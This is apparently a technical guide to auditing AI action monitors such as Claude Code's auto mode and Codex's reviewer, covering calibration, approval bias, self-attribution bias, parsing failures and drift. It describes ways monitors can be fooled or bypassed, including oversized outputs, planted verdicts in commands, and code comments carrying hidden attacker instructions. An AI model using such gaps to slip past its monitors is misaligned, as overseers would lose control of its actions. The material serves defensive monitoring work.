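If the intercept or slope is off, the operator can feed each score through the fitted regression to get a corrected risk. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. If three groups of equal size, ordered from lowest to highest score, have observed risks of 4%, 9% and 7%, it keeps the 4% and replaces the other two with their average, 8%. It can't improve the ranking of actions within a group, and if there are few dangerous actions, the differences in corrected risk between groups will be mostly due to chance.

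*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) used isotonic regression to align a cheap AI judge's scores with those of a more expensive one, GPT-5, on 4,961 chatbot prompts. In 50 runs, 95% intervals based on the raw scores never contained the value computed from GPT-5's labels. After calibration and a further bias correction, about 95% of the intervals contained it. Because the reference labels came from another model, the result doesn't show that the corrected scores matched human judgement.

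Landesberg and Narayan also tested whether a correction learned from one chatbot worked on others. They labeled a small sample of each chatbot's answers and checked whether the average difference between label and corrected score was zero. The correction passed for three similar chatbots but failed for one instructed to be unhelpful, whose true quality averaged 0.31 below its corrected scores. After a failure, Landesberg and Narayan recommend recalibrating or not reporting absolute values.

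An operator could run this test whenever the agent changes, but its power is limited because dangerous actions are rare. If 0.5% of actions are dangerous, a random sample of 2,000 reviewed actions would contain about 10 dangerous ones, and the average difference would have a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. The test could therefore easily miss scores that were a third too low. It could also pass when scores were too high for one tool and too low for another.

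A model's instructions can distort its probability estimates. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) asked four AI code reviewers for the probability that a proposed code change would fail its tests. They then told the reviewers that accepting a bad change was ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, and that they should reject any change with a failure risk of 9.1% or more. This should have affected only whether the reviewers accepted or rejected a change, but their stated probabilities moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, in no consistent direction.

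Much of that movement was ordinary variation, because the reviewers also gave different answers when the instructions stayed the same. Stating the costs added 2 to 7 points beyond that variation, though for one reviewer the addition could have been chance. The average Brier score still got worse by 0.032. The Mistral reviewer gave exactly the 9.1% threshold as its answer in 37 of 80 cases where the other evidence was reassuring, and never did so when the instructions omitted that figure.

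Kudum and colleagues recommend asking a model only for the risk and applying the costs in ordinary code. The code should block an action when

risk ≥ cost of a false block / (cost of a miss + cost of a false block)

With a ratio of ten to one, the threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%. When Kudum and colleagues applied this threshold to probabilities from the instructions that weighted both errors equally, all four reviewers had lower losses than with probabilities from the ten-to-one instructions. None had a lower loss than rejecting every change would have produced, but half of the changes in the test were faulty. Where nearly all actions are harmless, blocking everything would produce much higher losses, so a monitor's scores could still be useful at that threshold.

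## Testing for bias toward approval

An unbiased monitor could have the 99.2% approval rate in the running example, because 99.5% of the actions are harmless. To show that a monitor is biased toward approval, an auditor needs either reference labels or an experiment that tests whether changing one detail changes the decision. Most of the published evidence comes from experiments, and an operator can repeat several of them on its own log.

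### A shifted threshold or weaker discrimination

When a monitor starts to miss more dangerous actions, it may now require more evidence before it blocks, or it may have become worse at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that each action gives the monitor some amount of evidence of danger, and that the monitor blocks the action when this amount exceeds a threshold. It also assumes that the amounts for harmless actions follow a bell curve, and that those for dangerous actions follow another with the same width but a higher average.

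Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas for discrimination, d′ (read "d-prime"), and for the criterion, c. With H for the share of dangerous actions that the monitor blocks and F for the false block rate,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(97.5%) is 1.96. Here d′ is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, and c is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the threshold. A positive c means the monitor leans toward approval.

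In the running example, H is 83% and F is 0.4%, so d′ is 0.95 + 2.65, or 3.6. Suppose the catch rate then falls to 66%, which doubles the miss rate. The cause depends on what happened to the false block rate:

| | As validated | Threshold shifted | Discrimination weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 83% | 66% | 66% |
| False block rate | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.4% |
| d′ | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| c | 0.85 | 1.39 | 1.12 |
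| Blocks per week | 813 | 400 | 728 |
| Share of blocks that were correct | 51% | 83% | 45% |

Once the operator knows that the miss rate has doubled, relabelling 200 blocked actions is enough to tell a bias toward approval from weaker discrimination, provided the base rate hasn't changed much. The criterion is less useful on its own because it rises in both cases. It is measured from the point halfway between the monitor's average scores for harmful and harmless actions, and weaker discrimination moves that point even when the monitor's threshold for blocking an action hasn't changed.

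*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a shifted threshold calls for recalibration, while poor discrimination calls for a more capable model. Recalibration means changing the cutoff for a monitor that gives numerical scores, or rewriting the instructions for one that answers yes or no. If the monitor's discrimination has weakened, recalibrating it to catch as much as before blocks many more harmless actions. With a d′ of 3.1, getting the catch rate back to 83% would raise the false block rate to 1.7%, or about 1,730 harmless actions a week instead of 398. Giving the monitor more context or more time to reason may work better.

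Chen and colleagues also show how far a threshold can move by itself. They gave five AI overseers 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant, sometimes wrongly, and varied how thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its answer. When the reviews shown as evidence didn't name the restaurant they described, more elaborate claims lowered the overseers' accuracy from 80% to 70%. The overseers still caught at least 99% of wrong recommendations, but they rejected 60% of correct ones, up from 39%. The threshold moved toward rejection rather than approval, and it moved much less in the two Claude Opus models than in the three open-weight ones. The review that exposed each error was always visible, so the result may not hold for errors that are harder to find.

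A positive criterion doesn't prove bias, because a monitor should demand more evidence when danger is rare. The threshold can instead be translated into the costs that would justify it. With b for the base rate,

cost of a miss / cost of a false block = (1 − b) / (b × e^(d′c))

At validation, the monitor in the running example behaves as if a miss were about 9 times as bad as a false block. After the shift, that ratio falls to 1.3. An operator who considers a miss 100 times as bad would want a lower threshold even on the first day.

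By the same calculation, auto mode's first stage alone has a d′ of about 2.9, compared with 3.6 for both stages. If the second stage had only raised the threshold until false blocks fell to 0.4%, the miss rate would have been about 41% instead of 17%, so rereading with reasoning seems to improve discrimination as well.

These values are rough, since the uncertainty in the 17% alone puts d′ anywhere from 3.2 to 4.0, a range wider than the drop from 3.6 to 3.1. The bell curves may also differ in width. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of the theory that allows for this. If the curve for dangerous actions were twice as wide as the other, a pure threshold shift would leave about 9 false blocks a week instead of 70. Both figures are far below 398, so the diagnosis would be the same.

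### Lenient AI judges

AI models that judge other models' work have often been too lenient. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, which the researchers call agreeableness bias. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with those rates would be right 91% of the time, compared with 92.5% for a judge that accepted everything.

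The threshold was only part of the problem. A judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and catches 25% of invalid feedback has a d′ of just 1.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest judge but was no better at telling valid feedback from invalid. It caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, which also gives a d′ of 1.1.

Jain and colleagues' remedy was a minority veto, which rejects an item if at least 4 of the 14 judges reject it. This caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. In an action monitor, such a rule would block too many harmless actions, since 4.5% of them would be about 4,500 a week in the running example. It would also miss many harmful ones, since all 14 judges accepted more than a quarter of the invalid items. An operator could instead use a veto to choose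 which approvals people relabel.

Newer models show the same tendency in several settings. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of 1,019 recorded runs by agents that operate computers. The judges accepted failed runs far more often than they rejected successful ones, and they relied more on the agent's account of its work than on the screenshots. Not every model shows this tendency. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests judgements about human rights, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged compliant answers, while ChatGPT did the reverse. The tendency can also be mild. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60% to 65% of the best small judges' errors were acceptances of wrong answers, though that share depends on how many wrong answers the test set contains.

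*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested the Claude 5.5 models on 90 code patches that had all passed a benchmark's tests. By stricter standards, 55 were wrong. Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort, and rejected 2 of the 35 correct patches at each setting, so more effort made it better at telling wrong patches from correct ones. When Haiku 5.5 went from low to medium effort, it caught 8 more wrong patches but rejected 5 more correct ones. The average of its accuracy on wrong patches and its accuracy on correct ones stayed at 58%, so it had mostly become stricter, though a few unreadable answers counted as rejections. Some of the models' apparent leniency may have been good judgement, because for 32 of the wrong patches, the failing test may have checked something the task didn't require.

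The examples in a judge's prompt can also shift its threshold for approval. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) gave a Llama 3.1 judge 200 fixed answers to questions about videos and changed only the four worked examples in its prompt. When three of the four examples were acceptances, the judge accepted 86% of the answers, while people accepted 56.5%. It wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7. When three of the four were rejections, it accepted 58%. Its ability to tell good answers from bad (d′) was 0.84 with the acceptance-heavy examples, within the range of 0.43 to 0.93 for the other sets, which points to a shifted threshold. The study tested one small model, and the acceptance-heavy examples also covered a different mix of questions.

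Overall accuracy can hide a change in how readily a monitor approves actions. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), longer prompts with more context lowered the judges' leniency score from 81% to 52%, while accuracy stayed between 96% and 97%. An operator that puts examples of allowed and forbidden actions in its monitor's prompt should therefore remeasure how often the monitor wrongly approves and wrongly blocks actions whenever those examples change.

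### When a model judges its own action

Some systems ask an agent to check its own action, in the same reply or in a follow-up question. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested the effect of this on ten models. They kept the action the same and changed only where it appeared. In the baseline, the user's message presented the action in a new conversation. In the other versions, the action was part of the model's own reply, and the model rated it in that reply or in its next turn.

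Khullar and colleagues had models rate code fixes they had written themselves, and measured the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. The AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the fix in a new conversation, 0.89 when it did so in the same reply and 0.92 in the next turn. If the ratings of working and failing fixes follow bell curves of equal width, d′ fell from 3.3 to 1.7 and 2.0. The models raised their ratings of failing fixes more than those of working ones, so a stricter cutoff could not fully correct the problem.

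In another test, monitors reviewed insecure code that models had written because of attackers' instructions hidden in code comments. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve the code when the conversation presented it as the monitor's own earlier work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Merely telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code changed the average rating by less than half a point in most cases. More reasoning made no consistent difference.

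Fixed test sets tend to hide this bias because they usually contain actions that people or other models produced. When Khullar and colleagues used another model's code, the AUROC was 0.99 in all three formats. A developer with only that test set would see no harm in the follow-up question, which is cheaper because it reuses the agent's conversation. The developer would then choose a cutoff that lets through too many of the model's own mistakes. Logged actions avoid this problem only until the developer upgrades the model, because the old log then contains a different model's actions.

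The obvious fix for this bias is to start the review in a new conversation. Auto mode already sends its classifier a stripped transcript in a separate request, so it should avoid the worst of the bias. Khullar and colleagues tested short, simple tasks, so they don't know how strong the bias would be in long sessions.

A monitor could also favour agents from its own model family, but comparing error rates alone can't establish this, because different agents make different mistakes and some mistakes are harder to catch. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), judges seemed to favour their own family until the researchers accounted for the types of fault.

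### People who approve by habit

People lean toward approval as well. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. It also ran auto mode on the same commands. The testers caught 13.6% and auto mode caught 89%:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
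| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode approved | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Because both judged the same commands, the right comparison is McNemar's test. It ignores the 247 commands on which they agreed, since those can't favour either side. If auto mode and the testers were equally good, the 806 disagreements would split about evenly. With x disagreements in one direction and y in the other, the test statistic is

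(x − y)² / (x + y)

and a value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Here it is 794² / 806, or 782. The difference between the catch rates is 75 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 73 to 78.

When there are few disagreements, the auditor should calculate the exact probability, treating each disagreement as a fair coin toss. In Shen and colleagues' study, Opus at high effort caught 13 wrong patches that it had accepted at low effort, and accepted 1 that it had caught at low effort. The chance of at least 13 heads in 14 tosses is 15 in 16,384, or about 0.09%.

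Chance can't explain Anthropic's result, but the study's design limits what we can conclude from it. Every planted command was dangerous, so the experiment gives no false block rate, which is needed to calculate d′ or c. A tester who refused everything would have scored 100%. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, which may have made them less careful. The planted commands probably had little to do with the user's task, which makes them easier to catch for a monitor that compares actions with the user's request. The 89% is also little evidence about actions where consent is ambiguous, and Anthropic ran the study on its own product.

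People's catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Plans give people more to disagree with, so habit may explain only part of that gap.

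Approval fatigue matters when auditing a monitor because users' approvals become part of the evidence. A click after 50 earlier prompts is weak evidence that the user considered the action. A monitor that treats that click as permission for similar actions will approve them based on a decision the user may not have thought about.

### Replaying logged actions in matched pairs

An operator can test for these biases by replaying logged actions with one detail changed:

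1. Choose actions with reference labels, at most one per session. Blocked actions are the cheapest source of dangerous ones.
2. Write a second version of each that differs in one detail, and have a reviewer confirm that the correct decision is still the same.
3. Run the monitor on both versions, and run it on the unchanged version a second time.
4. Count how many decisions change in each direction.

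The detail has to be in text that the monitor receives. For example, auto mode's classifier is never given the agent's prose, so changing that prose would not test the classifier for bias toward approval.

| Detail | Change | Sign of bias toward approval |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Present the action in a new conversation, or as the monitor's own earlier turn | More approvals of its own work |
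| Framing | Add a reassuring comment or file name to the command | More approvals with the reassurance |
| Earlier approval | Add the user's approval of a similar but smaller action | More approvals of the larger action |
| Question | Ask "Should this be blocked?" or "Is this safe to approve?" | More approvals under one wording |

The wording of the question matters because some models are biased toward one answer. Dong and colleagues reversed their questions for 16 models and found that in four of them, an apparent reluctance to act was mostly a bias toward the word "no". In auto mode's first stage, "no" means approve. Thresholds can also change between releases. Two versions of Mistral Small with the same number of parameters fell on opposite sides of neutral, so the operator should repeat the replay after every model update.

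Running the unchanged version twice shows how often the monitor changes its mind for no reason. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract this from the effect of the detail:

excess = share of decisions changed by the detail − share changed by repetition

The correction can be substantial. In tests where judges chose the better of two answers, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9% of its verdicts on one set of prompts when given the same prompts again. But low variation doesn't rule out bias, because a judge that always prefers the first answer is perfectly consistent, as *Reliability without Validity* (2026) points out.

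Suppose an operator replays 400 dangerous actions. Repeating them without changes flips 12 of the monitor's decisions. Adding an earlier approval flips 36, with 30 going from block to approve and 6 from approve to block. That is a net shift toward approval of 24 in 400, or 6%. McNemar's statistic is 24² / 36, or 16, so the earlier approval does make the monitor more lenient.

The operator must compare two fresh runs rather than a fresh run and the logged decision. If all 400 actions came from the block log, random variation could only turn blocks into approvals, so an unbiased monitor would seem to have become more lenient.

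Lukassen and colleagues also recommend adding each detail where it could push the monitor toward the wrong answer. Reassurance should go on dangerous actions, because on harmless ones it can only push the monitor toward the right answer. The five LLM judges from 2026 in their study hardly reacted to the order of the answers or to claims about what most people preferred, but they still reacted to emotional tone and invented citations. A monitor that passes one of these tests may therefore fail another.

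### Evidence that looks like consent

Replays test only the details that somebody thought to change. To find others, reviewers can go through the misses and note anything the monitor might have taken for consent. Besides vague requests and earlier approvals, Anthropic's account of auto mode suggests looking for questions treated as instructions, such as "can we fix this?" When one agent delegates work to another, its instruction also appears where the user's message would normally be, so the monitor can mistake it for the user's consent.

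Finding such evidence in most misses doesn't prove that it caused them, because it may be just as common in the dangerous actions that the monitor blocked. Suppose reviewers find it in 60 of the 85 misses in the running example. If it appears in 353 of all 500 dangerous actions, the miss rate is 17% with or without it. If it appears in only 200, the miss rate is 30% with it and 8% without it. Reviewers therefore also need to look for it in a sample of correctly blocked actions. The operator can then remove the suspicious message from each miss and replay the case several times. If the monitor now usually blocks the action, the message probably caused the approval.

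Correcting this bias is harder than finding it. Anthropic tried changing its classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good. It also tested a version that read only the agent's tool calls, leaving out user messages that could be mistaken for consent. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Any replay set should therefore include actions that users did consent to, like the permitted contexts in Jing and colleagues' scenarios, so that the operator notices if a correction makes the monitor ignore real consent.

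## Finding and counting parsing failures

When a monitor gives no verdict, the surrounding software blocks the action, approves it or asks a person, and the log may record that response as the monitor's judgement. Even rare failures can distort the figures, because genuine blocks are rare too. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustrative snapshot, Auto-review rejected 7 of 720 requests. If another 0.5% of reviews had failed and been logged as rejections, the rejection count would have risen by about half.

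### How a review can end without a verdict

The table compares the behaviour of Claude Code, as described in Anthropic's error documentation, with that of the first version of Codex's reviewer, as implemented in *Add guardian approval MVP*.

| Failure | Claude Code | Early Codex reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed output | Blocks; a retry usually works | Blocks |
| Output cut off | Blocks | Blocks |
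| Timeout or outage | Blocks; the agent usually retries | Blocks, after 90 seconds for a timeout |
| Refusal by a separate safety filter | Blocks and tells the agent not to retry | Blocks, as after any review error |
| Overlong transcript | Blocks and shortens the conversation; if it can't, asks the user or, in unattended runs, blocks | Shortens the transcript and judges what is left |
| Action changed after review | Blocks; the agent can resubmit | – |

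Some failures are temporary, but others persist. Anthropic's API runs its own safety check, which can refuse the classifier's request because of something earlier in the conversation. Every later request includes the same text, so later classifier checks in the session are likely to fail too. On Amazon's cloud service, if a customer's account doesn't have access to the classifier's model, every classifier check fails until someone grants access.

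Users can attach small programs, called hooks, that rewrite a command after it is reviewed but before it runs. Claude Code then blocks the rewritten command because the verdict applied to the original. If the agent resubmits it, the log contains a block and an approval for nearly the same action, and neither the block nor its reason reflects a judgement about danger.

Codex's early reviewer shortened overlong transcripts by dropping older entries, and if the user's messages alone exceeded about 10,000 tokens, it left out the whole transcript. It also cut the middle out of any text in the proposed action longer than about 1,000 tokens. Markers showed where text was missing, and the model was instructed to be more cautious about gaps. But the log recorded an ordinary verdict even when the model had read only part of the command, so an auditor could easily miss the truncation. Auditors should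 record input truncation separately and compare error rates with and without it.

### Failures that look like a change in judgement

Before version 2.1.216 of Claude Code, an expired login token made every classifier request fail, and auto mode blocked every checked action until the token was valid again. If this affected 2% of reviewed actions in the running example, weekly blocks would rise from 813 to about 2,800, and the monitor would look on a chart as if it had suddenly become much stricter. The agent received messages that the classifier was unavailable, so an operator who had kept them could find the cause. Until version 2.1.229, though, those messages didn't distinguish a timeout from a rate limit or a server error.

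Refusals by the separate safety check were harder to spot because, before version 2.1.225, Claude Code gave the agent the same message for them as for a genuine block. It also counted them toward the limit of three blocks in a row. Suppose the check refused three requests in a row in each of 50 sessions. An auditor relying on those messages would count 963 blocks instead of 813, along with 50 sessions that stopped, supposedly because the agent kept trying dangerous actions. When users installed the new version, the extra blocks would disappear and the monitor would seem more lenient.

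Asking a person to decide can raise the error rates. Suppose 25 of the 500 dangerous actions occur in conversations that are too long for the monitor to check, and users catch only 13.6% of them, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught planted commands. Users would approve about 22 of the 25, whereas the monitor would have approved about 4. The share of dangerous actions that ran would rise from 17% to 20.5%. If the log doesn't record who made each decision, the increase looks like a bias toward approval in the monitor.

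Retries can inflate the count of failures. Since version 2.1.280, when Anthropic's servers run the review, Claude Code stops the agent after ten responses in a row without a verdict. Earlier versions never stopped the agent for this, so the same outage could produce far more log entries. An operator should count both the failed checks and the distinct actions that never received a verdict.

### How Codex separated failures from denials

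When a review failed, the first version of Codex's reviewer recorded a risk score of 100 and a risk level of "high", and mentioned the timeout or error only in the written rationale. Including these failures would badly distort a test of the scores. If 1% of reviews in the running example failed at random, about 1,000 actions would get the highest possible score, but only about 5 of them would be dangerous.

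A later change from March 2026, *Add Smart Approvals guardian review across core, app-server, and TUI*, gave each review a status of in progress, approved, denied or aborted, with no separate status for a timeout or an unreadable answer. *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (2026) describes a case that month in which an error in Microsoft's Azure service left reviews without an assessment, and Codex denied the actions. According to *When Guardian Approval Goes Wrong* (2026), timeouts also looked the same as policy denials until a fix in April, so an operator might rewrite a policy when the problem was a slow network.

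OpenAI's documentation now describes timeouts as separate from denials, and Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. In April, the OpenAI developer rhan-oai (2026), in *[codex-analytics] guardian review TTFT plumbing and emission* described a new log event that records each review's final status and the reason for any failure. The event leaves out the command and the rationale to protect privacy, so an auditor can use it to count failures but not for relabelling. Codex also keeps the reviewer's transcripts on the user's machine by default, which gives an auditor a second source.

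Counting failures also requires an identifier for each review. Until April, Codex tracked denials by the tool call's identifier. One shell command could trigger several reviews with the same identifier, and reviews of network access had none.

OpenAI's 99.1% approval rate comes from sessions in March, before these changes. If the calculation counted failed reviews as rejections, some of the remaining 0.9% were technical faults rather than judgements.

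### Failing open

Documented cases of failing open are harder to find. In June 2026, *fix(pi): fail closed on oversized post-tool hook errors* (internet-dot, 2026) corrected a third-party guard for coding agents that had allowed actions when its process crashed or timed out. The fix also shortened large tool outputs before review, because an oversized output could bypass the guard. This kind of gap is especially dangerous because an attacker who controls a web page or file can make it as long as they like.

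No public report appears to describe real damage caused by an action monitor whose parser defaulted to approval. Such damage would be hard to trace because the log would show what looked like an ordinary approval. Monitors that review completed actions always fail open in one sense, because the action has already happened and a missing verdict triggers no alert unless someone has set one up.

### How often outputs are unreadable

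Unreadable outputs can be common. In Jain and colleagues' study of AI judges, 9.7% of about 193,000 judgements had no usable label. The judges had to return their answers as JSON, a text format for structured data, and often left out a field or failed to copy the feedback they were judging. Smaller models tended to fail more often, so switching to a smaller, cheaper monitor will probably change the failure rate.

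Jain and colleagues repaired many of the answers by mapping labels such as "incorrect" to "invalid", matching feedback that the judges had copied inexactly, and accepting a line number when the judge had given a range. This reduced the share of missing labels to 3.5%. Majority voting's worst error in estimating how much of a model's feedback was valid fell from 14.8 to 4.8 percentage points, although the judgments themselves had not changed. Majority voting was sensitive to missing labels because an item needed 8 acceptances from 14 judges. If nine judges accepted an item but two of their answers were unreadable, the item failed.

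Jing and colleagues' study of authorisation contains a more extreme case. A guard model called PolicyGuard could write at most four tokens, and the parser accepted only a complete label. Of 160 answers, 67 were unreadable:

| | Forbidden requests | Permitted requests |
|---|---|---|
| Readable approval | 47 | 46 |
| Readable denial | 0 | 0 |
| Unreadable, so blocked | 33 | 34 |

Parsing failures accounted for every forbidden request that PolicyGuard stopped, 41% of the total. It stopped permitted requests just as often. Jing and colleagues kept all 160 cases in the denominators, so the miss rate was 47 of 80 forbidden requests, or 59%. Among answers that could be parsed, the miss rate was 100%.

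Unreadable answers can also hide good judgement. Jing and colleagues asked another model, Qwen3.5-9B, to return a decision with its supporting evidence as JSON. It let through none of the 80 forbidden requests, but it correctly denied only 22 and gave unreadable answers for the other 58. It also completed only 10 of the 80 permitted requests. The researchers then used schema decoding, which restricts a model to text that fits a required format. With every answer now readable, the model denied all 80 forbidden requests and approved 71 of the permitted ones. In three later runs with more random variation, it approved 6, 0 and 3 forbidden requests.

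### Why dropping failures misleads

Suppose an auditor tests a monitor on 200 dangerous actions. It catches 150, misses 34 and gives 16 unreadable answers. Dropping the unreadable answers gives a miss rate of 34 in 184, or 18.5%. This is right only if the monitor would have missed the other 16 at the same rate. Without that assumption, for m misses and u unreadable answers among n dangerous actions,

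m / n ≤ miss rate ≤ (m + u) / n

so the miss rate lies between 17% and 25%. The lower figure is also the share of dangerous actions that run if the software fails closed, and the higher figure is the share if it fails open. These bounds don't allow for chance. Using the lower end of the 95% interval for 17% and the upper end for 25% widens the range to between 12% and 31%.

For Qwen3.5-9B's unrepaired answers, the bounds are 0% and 72.5%. The repair later showed that the true figure was near the bottom of that range, which could not have been determined from the unreadable answers alone.

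Dropping failures is particularly misleading when they cluster in long or unusual transcripts, where the monitor may also make more mistakes. Suppose 400 of the 500 dangerous actions in the running example occur in short sessions, where the monitor misses 12%, and 100 occur in long sessions, where it misses 37%. The overall miss rate is 17%. If a fault then makes the monitor's answers unreadable in 90 of the 100 long cases, the miss rate among readable answers drops to about 13%. The monitor seems to have improved, but only because most of the long cases are no longer counted. Fixing the fault returns the miss rate to 17%, so the monitor then seems to have got worse.

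Reporting short and long sessions separately lets the auditor recover the 17% by weighting each group's miss rate by the number of dangerous actions in that group, including those with unreadable answers. This works only if parsing failures within each group are unrelated to the answer the monitor would have given. PolicyGuard's results suggest this condition may not hold, because none of its readable answers was a denial.

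In a live log, the auditor doesn't know how many of the failed reviews involved dangerous actions, but people can label a sample of them. Suppose 1,000 reviews in the running example fail, and people find 4 dangerous actions in a sample of 200. This gives an estimate of about 20 dangerous actions among the 1,000, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 50. The estimate is four times the number expected from the base rate. If there are 20, and the monitor missed 82 of the other 480 dangerous actions, its miss rate is between 16.4% and 20.4%, depending on how many of the 20 count as misses.

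The auditor can narrow the range further by resending the stored inputs to the same version of the monitor. This should work after most timeouts, but not when a safety filter blocks the same text every time.

### Checks that find these failures

An operator can find most of these problems with five checks:

1. Alongside the raw output, store the reason the monitor stopped, the time it took and the length of its input.
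2. Log "no verdict" as its own class with a cause, and record separately whether the action ran and who decided.
3. Run any new parser on old outputs before putting it into use.
4. Regularly send actions with known answers through the whole system.
5. Set an alarm on the no-verdict rate for each monitor version and range of transcript lengths.

Suppose the old parser failed on 1,000 of 100,000 stored outputs, and a new one reads 880 of those as approvals and 20 as blocks. The new parser also changes three other outputs from blocks to approvals. People should check those three first, because one of the two parsers must be wrong. Loose matching often causes such errors, since a search for "valid" also matches "invalid".

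Re-parsing leaves the model's original answers unchanged, but asking for a different output format can change its decisions. When Jing and colleagues asked for evidence in a fixed format instead of a bare decision, some requests became permitted and others stopped being permitted in five of six runs. An operator should treat a new output format as a new version of the monitor and measure its error rates again.

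A parser also needs its own tests, with answers that are difficult to read:

| Monitor output | Correct reading | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| A valid decision surrounded by prose | The decision | Needless blocks |
| A decision cut off halfway | No verdict | The parser guesses from the first words |
| "Not safe" | Block | The parser finds the word "safe" |
| A verdict quoted from the agent's command | No verdict | An attacker writes the verdict |
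| A score of 1 where the scale runs to 100 | The score, flagged for review | The model meant certain danger |

Codex's early parser had a test for a decision surrounded by prose. The parser first tried to read the whole answer as JSON. If that failed, it took everything from the first opening brace to the last closing one. This recovered useful answers, but if the monitor quoted a verdict and stopped before giving its own, the parser could accept the quoted one. Codex instructed the model to follow a fixed format, which made that unlikely.

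The operator should test the whole system with both actions known to be dangerous and actions known to be harmless. A completely broken monitor will pass every dangerous test if the software fails closed, because the software blocks everything, and every harmless test if it fails open, because the software allows everything. The operator should therefore check that the log contains a readable verdict as well as the right outcome. Some tests should place the action at the end of a long transcript, and some should deliberately cause a timeout to confirm what the software does.

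Alarms should track each monitor version separately, because an overall failure rate can hide a serious fault. Suppose 0.2% of reviews normally fail, or 200 a week, and a new monitor version that handles 1% of traffic fails 4% of the time. The weekly total rises only to about 238, an increase that one short outage could explain. But the new version has 40 failures where the operator would expect 2. The operator can use control charts to set the alarm threshold. The operator should also investigate a sudden drop to zero, because a software update may have started recording failures as blocks or approvals again.

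## Detecting drift over time

An operator that audits its monitor every week will get a different estimate of the miss rate each time, even if nothing has changed. In the running example, 2,000 random approvals might contain no misses one week and three the next, which would move the estimate from 0% to 26%. An operator that reacted to every swing would keep rewriting a monitor that works well. But sometimes the miss rate really has changed, and then the operator also needs to know why.

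### What can change

The monitor changes when the operator installs a new model or rewrites the prompt. Somebody usually knows when this happens, but a provider can also update the model without changing its name. A new agent may act in ways that the monitor handles less well. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in pre-deployment tests at the UK AI Security Institute, many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening. New traffic changes the mix of tasks, and a new policy changes which actions count as dangerous. The measured rate can also change while the monitor stays the same, because reviewers have become stricter or a new parser reads the outputs differently.

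Part of the evidence comes from stored cases, which the operator can send to the monitor again. These are logged actions with settled human labels.

| Cause | Monitor's decisions on stored cases | Measured miss rate on live traffic | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| New monitor model or prompt | Change | Usually changes | Run both versions on the same cases |
| New agent | Stay the same | May change | Compare agent versions within one week |
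| New traffic | Stay the same | May change | Compare rates within each tool and session length |
| New policy | Stay the same unless the prompt changed too | May change | Relabel one sample under both policies |
| Changed reviewers | Stay the same | May change | Have reviewers relabel old cases |

In the earlier example where hard cases became more common, comparing the miss rates within the easy and hard groups would have shown that the monitor itself had not gotten worse.

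Changes often arrive together. If a new monitor and a new agent go live on the same day, the operator can run both monitors on dangerous actions from both agents:

| | Old agent's actions | New agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Old monitor | 17% missed | 26% missed |
| New monitor | 14% missed | 21% missed |

The new monitor has a lower miss rate than the old one on both agents' actions, but the weekly audit would show the overall miss rate rising from 17% to 21%, and the operator would blame the new monitor. Rolling it back would raise the miss rate to 26%. The comparison is fair only if the operator found both agents' dangerous actions in the same way. It also can't separate the effect of a new agent from the effect of new traffic. To separate them, the operator would have to run both agents in the same week and assign sessions to them at random.

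### Sampled approvals and stored cases

Stored cases need far fewer labels than live traffic to reveal a change in the monitor. Write p₀ for the old rate and p₁ for the new one. The number of cases needed is approximately

n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when testing only for increases, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change. The formula assumes the operator knows the old rate exactly.

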